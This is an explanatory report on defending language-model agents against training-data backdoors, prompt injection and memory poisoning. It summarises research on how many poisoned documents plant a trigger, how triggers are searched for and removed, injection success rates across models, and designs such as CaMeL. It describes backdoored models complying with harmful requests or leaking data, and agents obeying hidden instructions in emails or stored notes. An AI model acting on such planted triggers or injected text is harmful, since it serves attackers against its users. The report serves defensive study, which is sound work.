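Training adjusts the weights so that the answers in the training examples become more probable. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write this out for a model that a developer fine-tunes on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples:

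θ = argmin Σ −log p(y | x, θ), summed over every example (x, y) in D_clean ∪ D_poison

Here x is a prompt, y is the example's answer, and p(y | x, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives that answer. The term −log p is small when that probability is high, and "argmin" means the weights that make the total as small as possible. The clean examples pair ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, while the poisoned examples pair prompts containing the trigger with the attacker's answer. Weights that fit both groups make the model's behaviour depend on the trigger. A rare trigger helps the attacker because few clean examples teach the model to respond to it normally.

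Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoored models with clean ones on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and the average scores differed by at most about 2.5%. The invoicing company could run a thousand sample invoices through its agent and see nothing wrong if none contained the attacker's phrase.

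### 250 documents at every size

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

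The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, making eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each.

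Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish. The team gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the output, which is high when tokens are hard to predict from the text before them. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

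For the largest model, the poison was a tiny share of the training data:

- 250 documents × about 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion training tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035%. The share fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not weaken. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the data, the figure in one earlier study, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length. Souly and colleagues note that more clean text could dilute the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, which would counteract the dilution.

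The team also ran experiments that needed less compute on a second backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When the team trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened varied with how they had distributed the poisoned examples, but they had only three such cases and drew no general rule.

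They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples remained the main factor in whether the attack worked, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The models mostly behaved normally when a prompt contained a string that resembled the trigger, so a tester who came close to guessing it could still miss the backdoor.

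### From gibberish to harmful actions

The two pretraining backdoors made models produce gibberish or switch languages, behaviours very different from an agent secretly emailing invoices to a stranger. Souly and colleagues chose these behaviours partly because they could measure them during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

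*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that the closest earlier pretraining studies also measured only chatbots' text output. It examines whether poisoned pretraining data can lead to an agent action after the full course of agent training.

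There is more evidence of harmful actions when the attacker can access a developer's fine-tuning data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) cites studies in which backdoored agents made malicious tool calls or leaked sensitive information. But someone who can only post text on the web usually can't access that data.

The figure of 250 documents isn't a safety threshold either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far training has progressed. Training in a different behaviour might take more or fewer documents.

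### When the share of poison matters

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern with another kind of poison. They fine-tuned models on short answers that looked harmless but gave the models a favourable attitude to a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. Doubling the number of poisoned examples made little difference when their share of the dataset stayed at 40%. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

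This doesn't refute the finding of Souly and colleagues, because the attacks train different behaviors. A rare trigger followed by gibberish is a conspicuous pattern, and little clean text counteracts it. Dilution may weaken a faint preference spread across thousands of ordinary answers because every clean answer counteracts it.

The attackers would also need different kinds of access. In most of their experiments, Draganov and colleagues poisoned the entire fine-tuning dataset, and in a version with a trigger they poisoned half. An attacker could do this by publishing a dataset for developers to download, but could hardly supply half of the web. Developers therefore have to worry about both a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pretraining collection and a small fine-tuning dataset that is poisoned throughout.

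### Checking where data and models come from

The hash check that NIST describes can confirm that a web page hasn't changed since someone put it on a dataset's list, but not that the page was harmless at that time. A similar check on a downloaded model can reveal that someone has replaced the file, but it won't detect a backdoor that came from the developer's own training data, because the genuine file contains it.

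Knowing which website a text came from may not help much in keeping out poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how attackers could add content to the many ordinary sites that accept it from outsiders. If that content survives web scraping and filtering, it can enter training data from a wide range of sites. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of training text. That is a far larger share than the attacks in their own experiments needed.

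Provenance is easier to establish for a fine-tuning dataset, which may have a single supplier, than for text from millions of pages. A developer who trains an agent by letting it practise tasks also needs to know who built the practice environment. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the data and the finished model, but they didn't measure how much provenance records would reduce the success of an attack. The records are more clearly useful after a bad dataset is discovered, when the developer needs to know which models were trained on it.

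### Filtering the data

Before training, a developer can try to remove suspicious examples. The 250-document result sets a high standard for such a filter. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and the filter removed 90% of them, 250 would remain.

Draganov and colleagues tested eleven data-level defences, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. The others included filters for unusual word frequencies, language models that judged the examples, statistical methods for finding outliers, and a model that rewrote every answer. Some defences had information that no real defender would have. For example, one language-model judge received a full description of the attack and its target.

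The word-frequency filter and the language-model judge caught every poisoned example in an older attack that used a conspicuous trigger word. Against Phantom Transfer, neither type flagged more than 6% of the examples, even with inside information. They flagged a similar share of clean data, so they probably flagged most of those examples for reasons unrelated to the poison.

The team then fine-tuned models on the remaining data and asked each one 50 variants of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, named Catholicism in 64% of its answers after the random removal and in 66% after filtering by the fully informed judge. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped the attack meant to make GPT-4.1 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, favour Stalin, but the other three attacks on that model still succeeded in 34% to 56% of answers.

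Rewriting the answers had a larger but less consistent effect. For GPT-4.1 Mini, it reduced mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, but mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That understates the change for Reagan, but much of the poisoning remained, since the model still named the attacker's choice in about a quarter of its answers.

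The filters failed even though the defenders knew exactly what to look for. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless, but they didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern. A filter that searches for triggers can also fail because the trigger may not appear in the training text. Souly and colleagues cite work in which the attacker taught a model to respond to such a prompt.

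### Rewriting with trusted examples

Halloran and Bhatt had more success by rewriting fine-tuning data to counter five established backdoor attacks. Before training, their method searches a trusted collection for texts similar to each training example. A language model then rewrites the example, using those texts in its context as a guide to what harmless data looks like.

The method reduced the average success of the attacks from 74.6% to 30.7% across four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Rewriting without the trusted texts left it at 40% to 43%. Halloran and Bhatt also tested two defences that work at later stages:

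- CROW changes the fine-tuning process to discourage the model from learning a trigger, and left average success at 68.6%.
- CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens while the finished model is writing, and left average success at 49.0%.

CleanGen did slightly better than rewriting on one of the four models, but it was much slower. In a timing test, preparation, fine-tuning and answering together took 4.7 minutes without a defence, 6.5 minutes with rewriting and 33.7 minutes with CleanGen. Rewriting also did not lower the average score across seven standard tests of ability.

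The method even helped against poison without a trigger. In one experiment, 2% of a 5,000-example dataset encouraged compliance with harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 72.0% of such requests after training on the original dataset, but with only 33.4% when the defenders first rewrote the data with trusted texts. Plain paraphrasing didn't help, as the model still complied with 73.3%.

The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need the full training data, a collection of trusted texts and a model to do the rewriting. Halloran and Bhatt prove mathematically that trusted texts make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not how likely. Their tests covered only fine-tuning, and rewriting a pretraining collection of trillions of tokens would be a much larger job. They also didn't test Phantom Transfer, which survived a simpler form of rewriting.

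### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A developer who no longer has the training data, or doesn't trust the checks on it, can examine the finished model. Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on models poisoned with a pro-Reagan attitude. In the simplest, they asked questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had another model judge whether anything seemed wrong. The judge flagged the poisoned model in every evaluation, but it also flagged an unpoisoned one in 30% of evaluations. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

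Direct questioning worked substantially worse when the planted attitude appeared only with a trigger. An auditor who asks enough questions can notice a general bias, but will find a backdoor only if one of those questions activates the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to test whether a defender can recover the trigger itself. It contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for. However, the defender has no training data or clean copy of the model, and can't be sure the model has a backdoor.

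The most successful method, also the simplest, was to add each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and rank the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the team had put the real trigger on the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger once it is among the candidates, which is easier than finding one from scratch. Three methods that searched for a trigger by following the model's gradients (the directions in which small changes to the input have the most effect) never found it. They kept finding strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

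Such strings also cause trouble for the ranking. In one model that Hughes and colleagues had trained to label dangerous requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so first place for the real trigger meant nothing. To separate triggers from these false alarms, the team looked inside the model and calculated a ratio for each candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) ÷ σ₁(prompt without c)

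For an attack that stops a model from refusing harmful requests, σ₁ measures how much a small change in the input can alter the connection between the weights and the model's tendency to refuse. A real trigger makes the model bypass refusal, so σ₁ falls and the ratio is low. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.8 removed most false alarms and kept nearly all the real triggers.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching for odd results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, where some backdoored models differed from clean copies of the same models by up to 10%. But the defender in their scenario doesn't have a clean copy to compare against.

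Longer triggers would be harder to find because the number of possible combinations grows with each added token. 24,000 tokens already form 576 million ordered pairs, and the invoice attacker's phrase might have five or six tokens. Some triggers have no fixed wording. In one ToxScreen attack, any reference to a particular person made the model negative. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model recognising a situation, and they leave open how to recover a trigger that a few tokens can't describe.

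### Removing a backdoor from the weights

If the defender does know the trigger, removal can work very well. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, compare the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) with and without the trigger. The average difference gives a direction, b, that represents the backdoor. Their method, NEEDLE, then edits the weights so that the chosen layers no longer write anything in that direction:

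W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

W is a table of weights in one layer and W′ is the edited version. The vector u is the part of b that doesn't overlap with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Because bᵀu equals ‖u‖², multiplying both sides by bᵀ gives bᵀW′ = 0, so the edited weights have no output along b. Using u instead of b matters because the two behaviours share some internal directions. In one test, removing b without this protection increased harmful responses by 14 percentage points, while the full method increased them by about 6.

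NEEDLE reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.5% to 1.7% on one model with 4 billion parameters and from 99.1% to 5.0% on another. It completely removed a backdoor that inserted a secret key into computer code, the attack in the study most like a data leak. The models lost less than 1% of their ability on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left the average attack success rate at 65% to 69%.

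Iwahana and colleagues' method can weaken a backdoor when the defender knows the attacker's goal but not the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with the same goal and a known trigger, then trains the model to respond safely to that trigger. This also weakens the original backdoor, apparently because backdoors with the same goal change the model's activations in similar ways. In tests on backdoors that made Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 78–93% to 1–7% for three types of trigger.

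The method became unreliable when the defender guessed the attacker's goal incorrectly. For example, when the defender planted a backdoor that made the model insult users, the method did not reliably remove an attacker's backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the defence and design a backdoor to behave differently inside the model.

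A defence that works on one model or against one type of backdoor may fail on another, so developers can't assume that it will work on a new model. In tests by Kim and colleagues, CROW reduced average attack success to 5% on one model, which lost 15% of its ability, but left attack success at 63% on the other. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of the network, in the hope that backdoors occupy only a small area. Removing half of the attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) roughly halved the success of backdoors that stop a model from refusing requests. For backdoors that made answers negative, removing 90% of the parts targeted for pruning increased attack success, and the model lost most of its general ability.

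### What a customer of a rented model can do

Without the weights or the original training data of its rented model, the invoicing company can't use most of these controls.

| Control | What the defender needs | Can the invoicing company use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks | Records of where the data and model came from | Only by asking the supplier |
| Filtering | The training data | Only for data that the company supplies for fine-tuning |
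| Rewriting with trusted examples | The training data, a trusted collection and a rewriting model | Only for data that the company supplies for fine-tuning |
| Ranking possible triggers | A known bad behaviour and a very large number of queries | In principle |
| Telling triggers from false alarms by the ratio ρ | The weights and a known bad behaviour | No |
| NEEDLE | The weights and the trigger | No |
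| Planting and removing a second backdoor | The weights, control of fine-tuning and the attacker's goal | No |

The company could rank possible triggers without seeing the weights, but a search on the scale of ToxScreen would take 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million queries and cover only single tokens. Testing the agent on real invoices from the company's customers, with a mail tool that doesn't send anything, would be cheaper and more likely to cover phrases that occur in the agent's work. If the test found no triggers, the company would still know little about phrases that first appear after it.

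If the company fine-tunes the rented model on its old correspondence, it controls that dataset and can check and rewrite it. It could also switch to an open model that it runs itself. With the weights, it could search for triggers and edit out any it found, but it would need staff who can do this work and would probably still lack the pretraining data.

If the company rents its model, it depends on the supplier's checks and on its own limits on what the agent may do. If a backdoor ever activates, the company's record of that session will contain the trigger, which the supplier may not have and would need in order to remove the backdoor with NEEDLE. The company should keep full records of what its agent read, including the text of the invoices, and ask before signing a contract whether the supplier will investigate them.

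## Can an agent read hostile text safely?

A company that rents its model has little say over the training data, but it chooses the software that passes emails and web pages to the model. It can therefore do more about prompt injection than about a backdoor. It still can't get a model that ignores every hostile instruction. In published tests, the best models resist nearly all attacks, but attackers who can keep trying succeed in some situations.

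### Why the model can't keep instructions and data apart

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first account of indirect injection, in which an attacker leaves text where an application will retrieve it. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on code-completion tools and on Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4. When Bing's chat read the web page open in a user's browser, it could follow instructions in text hidden from the user.

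Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model process retrieved text to letting a computer run a stranger's code. They noted that injecting instructions into that text takes less skill and money than planting a backdoor, and almost no knowledge of the model. They also foresaw that an attacker might get an injection copied into memory, where it would persist across sessions.

The weakness comes from how a language model produces text. At each step, it calculates

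p(next token | s ∥ x ∥ c ∥ o)

Here s is the system prompt, and x, c and o are again the user's request, the recalled memories and the tool results. Every part of this sequence can change the probability of the next token. If the software adds a label before an email, the label becomes more tokens in the same sequence. Training can teach the model to give weight to such labels, but the email still affects the calculation.

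Databases don't have this problem if programmers use them properly. Suppose the invoicing company's website looks up customers by name. If the program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, a "name" with the right punctuation can end the intended command and start another. Escaping prevents this by marking the punctuation as ordinary characters. A parameterised query is safer still. The program sends the command with a blank in it, and the database treats whatever fills the blank as a value. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the NCSC, that the database engine can then never interpret the visitor's input as an instruction.

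Escaping, like the encoding that protects web pages from hostile scripts, depends on a fixed grammar that separates commands from values, and English has no such grammar. "Please copy this to our auditor" contains nothing to escape. To remove that sentence, a program would first have to understand its meaning, so the program would probably be another language model with the same weakness.

An agent should follow some of the instructions it reads in emails. If a customer writes "please put our order number in the subject line", the company wants the agent to do it. The customer has a right to ask for that, but not to have invoices copied to an outside address. Even a perfect method of recognising instructions would not determine which requests the customer has a right to make.

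*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a leak as an injection that lets the attacker learn something about the user's data that the attacker could not have learned through the task with any input of their own. For example, a customer is entitled to ask for their own balance, so an injection that reveals it to them is not a leak, but one that reveals another customer's balance is.

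### The NCSC's advice is to limit the damage

The NCSC doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully mitigated. It bases this judgement on how current models work, and nobody has proved that a complete fix is impossible. David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can normally repair such a program, but David C argues that they can't remove the risk from a language model.

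A designer should therefore ask what would happen if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly. David C recommends safeguards that restrict what the system can do and don't depend on a language model. He quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, while it is processing that text. Under this rule, a model reading a customer's email could help with that customer's bill but couldn't send invoices to anyone else. David C says the task may not suit a language model if the business can't tolerate the remaining risk.

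He also advises companies to record the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

### Detectors and sanitisers

An input detector inspects text before the agent uses it. The simplest version blocks known phrases, but David C warns against relying on it because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. PIGuard, a more capable detector, is a model trained to recognise injections. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes how PIGuard's developers released it with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that often occur in attacks. NotInject measures how often these words trigger false alarms.

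False alarms matter in an office, where "Please ignore the previous invoice and use the attached one" is an ordinary billing email. Suppose a company receives 1,000 emails a day, one of them hostile, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It would flag about ten harmless emails a day and miss one attack every 20 days or so. Staff who get used to releasing the harmless emails may also release an attack that the detector caught.

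A sanitiser edits the text instead of blocking it. DataFilter, another system that *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* discusses, reads the user's request together with the outside text and tries to remove only the injected part. The agent could then still get the order number from an email that also contains a hostile line. But the sanitiser has to identify which sentences don't belong, and it may miss a false billing address in a billing email because an address is expected there.

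Some detectors examine the agent's behaviour. According to *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026), MELON replays a session with part of it masked to test whether the content of a tool result changed what the agent did. It doesn't need to recognise hostile wording, but many legitimate actions also depend on what the agent has read.

*CARI* (2026) summarises evaluations with adaptive attackers, who adjust their text to the defence. These evaluations have shown that a defence that looks effective against a fixed set of attacks may be possible to bypass. Detectors can still stop careless attackers and make the others work harder.

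### Teaching the model whom to obey

Software can mark outside text so that the model is less likely to treat it as an instruction. Spotlighting, which Microsoft tested, changes the text itself, for example by adding marks throughout an email. Simple tags around the email can help too, but an attacker who knows the tags could imitate the closing one and make the rest of the email look as though it came from the company. Polymorphic Prompt Assembling makes this harder by varying the separators and the layout of the prompt.

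Marks only help if the model takes them into account, so developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The system prompt typically ranks first, then the user, then text that tools return. The training examples contain conflicting instructions, such as a manager's request to summarize an email that contains a different instruction, and developers reward the model for following the higher-ranked source. This instruction-hierarchy training adds no cost for the company that deploys the agent, and it works on attacks with no suspicious wording. It makes the model less likely to obey a hostile email, but the model may still do so.

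Training agents on more injection attacks doesn't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that it left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may repeat the same attack many times, so a model can train on thousands of examples that cover only a few kinds.

A model's robustness can also differ greatly between direct and indirect attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the model's robustness at 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect injection, which means failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. The invoicing company needs the figure for indirect injection because its main worry is emails from strangers, not its own managers.

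### Attack rates in 2026

A failure rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker had. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 3%, the attacker would have about a 37% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. Sending 15 emails costs almost nothing.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a mid-2026 model, gives unusually detailed figures. The tests of coding and computer use (operating programs through the screen) used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Shade had already practised on the coding scenarios against earlier models. For the browser test, professional testers supplied the attacks. The table below shows results with extended thinking, in which the model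 reasons at length before it acts. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Model and task | Attempts per scenario | Model alone | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
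| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

In the coding and computer use tests, the added safeguards were probes, which are input detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test used "auto mode", which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attacker has to get past both.

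Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, but the two numbers in each cell can give different impressions. In coding with probes, fewer than one attempt in 500 succeeded against Opus 5, yet the attacker succeeded at least once in four of the 40 scenarios. In computer use without probes, all of the roughly 15 successful attempts came from a single scenario, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded. A company whose work resembled that scenario would face a much higher risk than the 0.54% average.

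Probes helped some models less than others. For Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, they lowered the share of successful coding attempts only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11.

The Decoder reported the browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. Attackers succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, which is strong evidence of improvement. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. The attackers also had only ten attempts at each scenario, compared with 200 in the other tests. On the other hand, Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the exact setup they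 are attacking and risk discovery with each attempt.

Comparing figures from different system cards is unreliable because the tests change. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test without any safeguards. The later Opus 4.8 did worse in the newer coding test, perhaps because Anthropic used a stronger attacker. The February card also shows that repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. In computer use with extended thinking, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

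Comparing companies is even harder. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish different kinds of safety documents and use different injection tests, if they publish results at all.

Outside tests allow a better comparison. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the UK and US government institutes that test AI. Participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary for Gray Swan, that 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models and that no model withstood them all.

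NIST reports that attacks which beat more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a robust model and use it against many weaker ones.

Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports these chances of a success within 15 attempts:

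- 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8
- 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company
- 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that series, and 43.9% for its sibling Luna

Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker given 15 of them would have succeeded at least once about 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured rate. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed in others no matter how many times the attacker tried.

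Newer models have since matched or beaten these results. Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), although the card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported Gray Swan's latest figures for how often an attack succeeded within 15 attempts. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so small differences from the earlier figures mean little.

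The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and a company that moves to an open model to control the weights could make injection much easier. Price can matter too. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But on a Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated programs through the screen, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

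### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Even a 2% chance of failure may be too high for an agent that can make payments. Some developers therefore assume that hostile text will fool the model and design the software so that little harm results. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, with one of the first major publications on this approach. Their design, CaMeL, separates control flow (which steps the agent takes) from data flow (which values pass between the steps). CaMeL belongs to a group that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* calls plan-then-execute agents.

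Suppose a manager at the invoicing company writes, "Send this customer the March invoice, and put the order number from their latest email in the subject line." In a design like CaMeL, a planning model receives this request and a list of available tools, but not the email. The model writes a short program, and the software records where each value in the program comes from.

| Step | What the program does | Source of the resulting value |
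|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the March invoice | The company's accounts |
| 2 | Looks up the customer's billing address | The customer database |
| 3 | Opens the customer's latest email | The customer |
| 4 | Asks a model without tools to extract the order number | The customer |
| 5 | Sends the invoice to the address, with the order number as subject | |

If the email contains an instruction to send a copy to an outside address, only the model in step 4 reads it. That model may well be fooled, but it can't send anything. The worst it can do is return the wrong text as an order number, which the program then puts in the subject line of an email to the customer. The plan has only one sending step, and the email's contents can't add another.

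A fixed plan isn't enough if the plan itself takes an important value from an untrusted source. The manager might write, "Send it to the address they gave in their email." The program would then use an address that an attacker could have supplied. Before every tool call, the software therefore checks a policy. For the mail tool, the company could use this one:

send(r, m) is allowed only if src(r) ⊆ {manager, customer database} and r ∈ readers(m)

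Here r is the recipient, m is the message, src(r) is the set of sources the recipient's address came from, and readers(m) is the set of people allowed to see everything in the message. The first condition blocks any address that came from an email. The second stops the agent from sending one customer's invoice to another customer, even if both addresses are in the database. When a check fails, the software can refuse the call or ask the manager to confirm it.

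Other systems use parts of the same idea. FIDES tracks two labels on each piece of data, one for how much to trust it and one for how secret it is. Progent lets a developer write rules for which tools an agent may use and how. AgentSpec also enforces rules on the agent's behaviour while it runs. None of these depends on spotting an attack by its wording, so an attacker can't get past them just by rephrasing the attack.

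This protection makes the agent less flexible. A manager can't ask it to "go through the inbox and do whatever the customers need", because nobody can write that plan before reading the emails. The software could make a new plan after each email, but then the email would influence the plan. Labels also spread, so if a summary draws on ten trusted records and one stranger's email, the whole summary becomes untrusted. After a few more steps, almost every action may need approval. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* mentions a more permissive way of tracking labels that reduces this problem.

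A test of such a design must count both the attacks that succeed and the ordinary tasks the agent still completes, since an agent that refused every action would stop every attack but do no useful work. AgentDojo measures both in a simulated environment where agents do office work while researchers attack them. The invoicing company's agent could probably still do most of its work, because sending a monthly invoice takes much the same steps every time. An assistant that handles varied requests from a shared mailbox would lose more of its usefulness.

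The guarantee also depends on three things outside the model: the request the planner sees must really come from the manager, the labels must be correct, and the policy must cover every tool that could do harm.

### What happens when the text comes from memory

How well each of these defences works on a poisoned note depends on how the software treats recalled memories.

An input detector can only examine text that passes through it. If it scans tool results, it may scan a note that the agent retrieves with a search tool but miss one that the software loads at the start of a session. Even a detector that scans every note may not flag a poisoned one. Dash and colleagues tested four existing injection defences on memory attacks and found that none combined a high detection rate with few false alarms.

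When a model is trained to rank its sources, developers must still decide where memory ranks. If a memory note has the same rank as the user's request, a false preference has the same authority as the manager's instructions. If the note goes into the system prompt, as Claude Code's user memories did before the MemoryTrap fix, it may outrank the manager. Ranking notes as low as web pages would be safer, but the agent might then ignore preferences the manager asked it to remember.

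CaMeL's protection can fail completely at this point, even if all its software works as intended. Suppose the manager says, "Send the March invoice in the usual way." The planner has to look up the usual way in the agent's notes. If the design labels memory as trusted, the planner may read a poisoned note about forwarding outgoing invoices and add a second sending step to the plan. The recipient's address is labeled "memory", so a policy that treats memory as trusted allows the email. The rule that untrusted text can't choose actions no longer protects the company, because the design treats the attacker's text as trusted once it is saved.

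The company could label all memory as untrusted and keep it away from the planner. The agent then couldn't use a customer's invoice preferences when deciding what to do. With lasting source labels like those Louck proposes, the planner could receive the manager's preferences but not a stranger's.

Another approach is to search the agent's saved files. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* proposes DASGuard, which looks for text in them that could steer the agent's behaviour, traces it to a trusted or untrusted source and removes anything unauthorised. This could catch the forwarding preference before a planner reads it, but it might miss a false fact.

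*Utility Under Attack* (2026) argues that limits on control flow don't prevent a model from treating untrusted data as true. An attacker's email might leave a false note that a customer has 90 days to pay. When the manager asks about that customer's terms, the agent can follow the correct plan, look up the note and give the wrong answer. The manager may then hold back a payment reminder, even though the agent made no forbidden tool calls.

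## Do prompt injection defences protect what an agent stores?

Prompt injection defences only partly protect an agent's memory. In tests by Dash and colleagues, the best injection detector caught 84% of the attacks that were recognisable from their wording, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. An office agent reads and saves ordinary information all day, so it also needs checks when it writes to memory.

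### Four ways to write a memory

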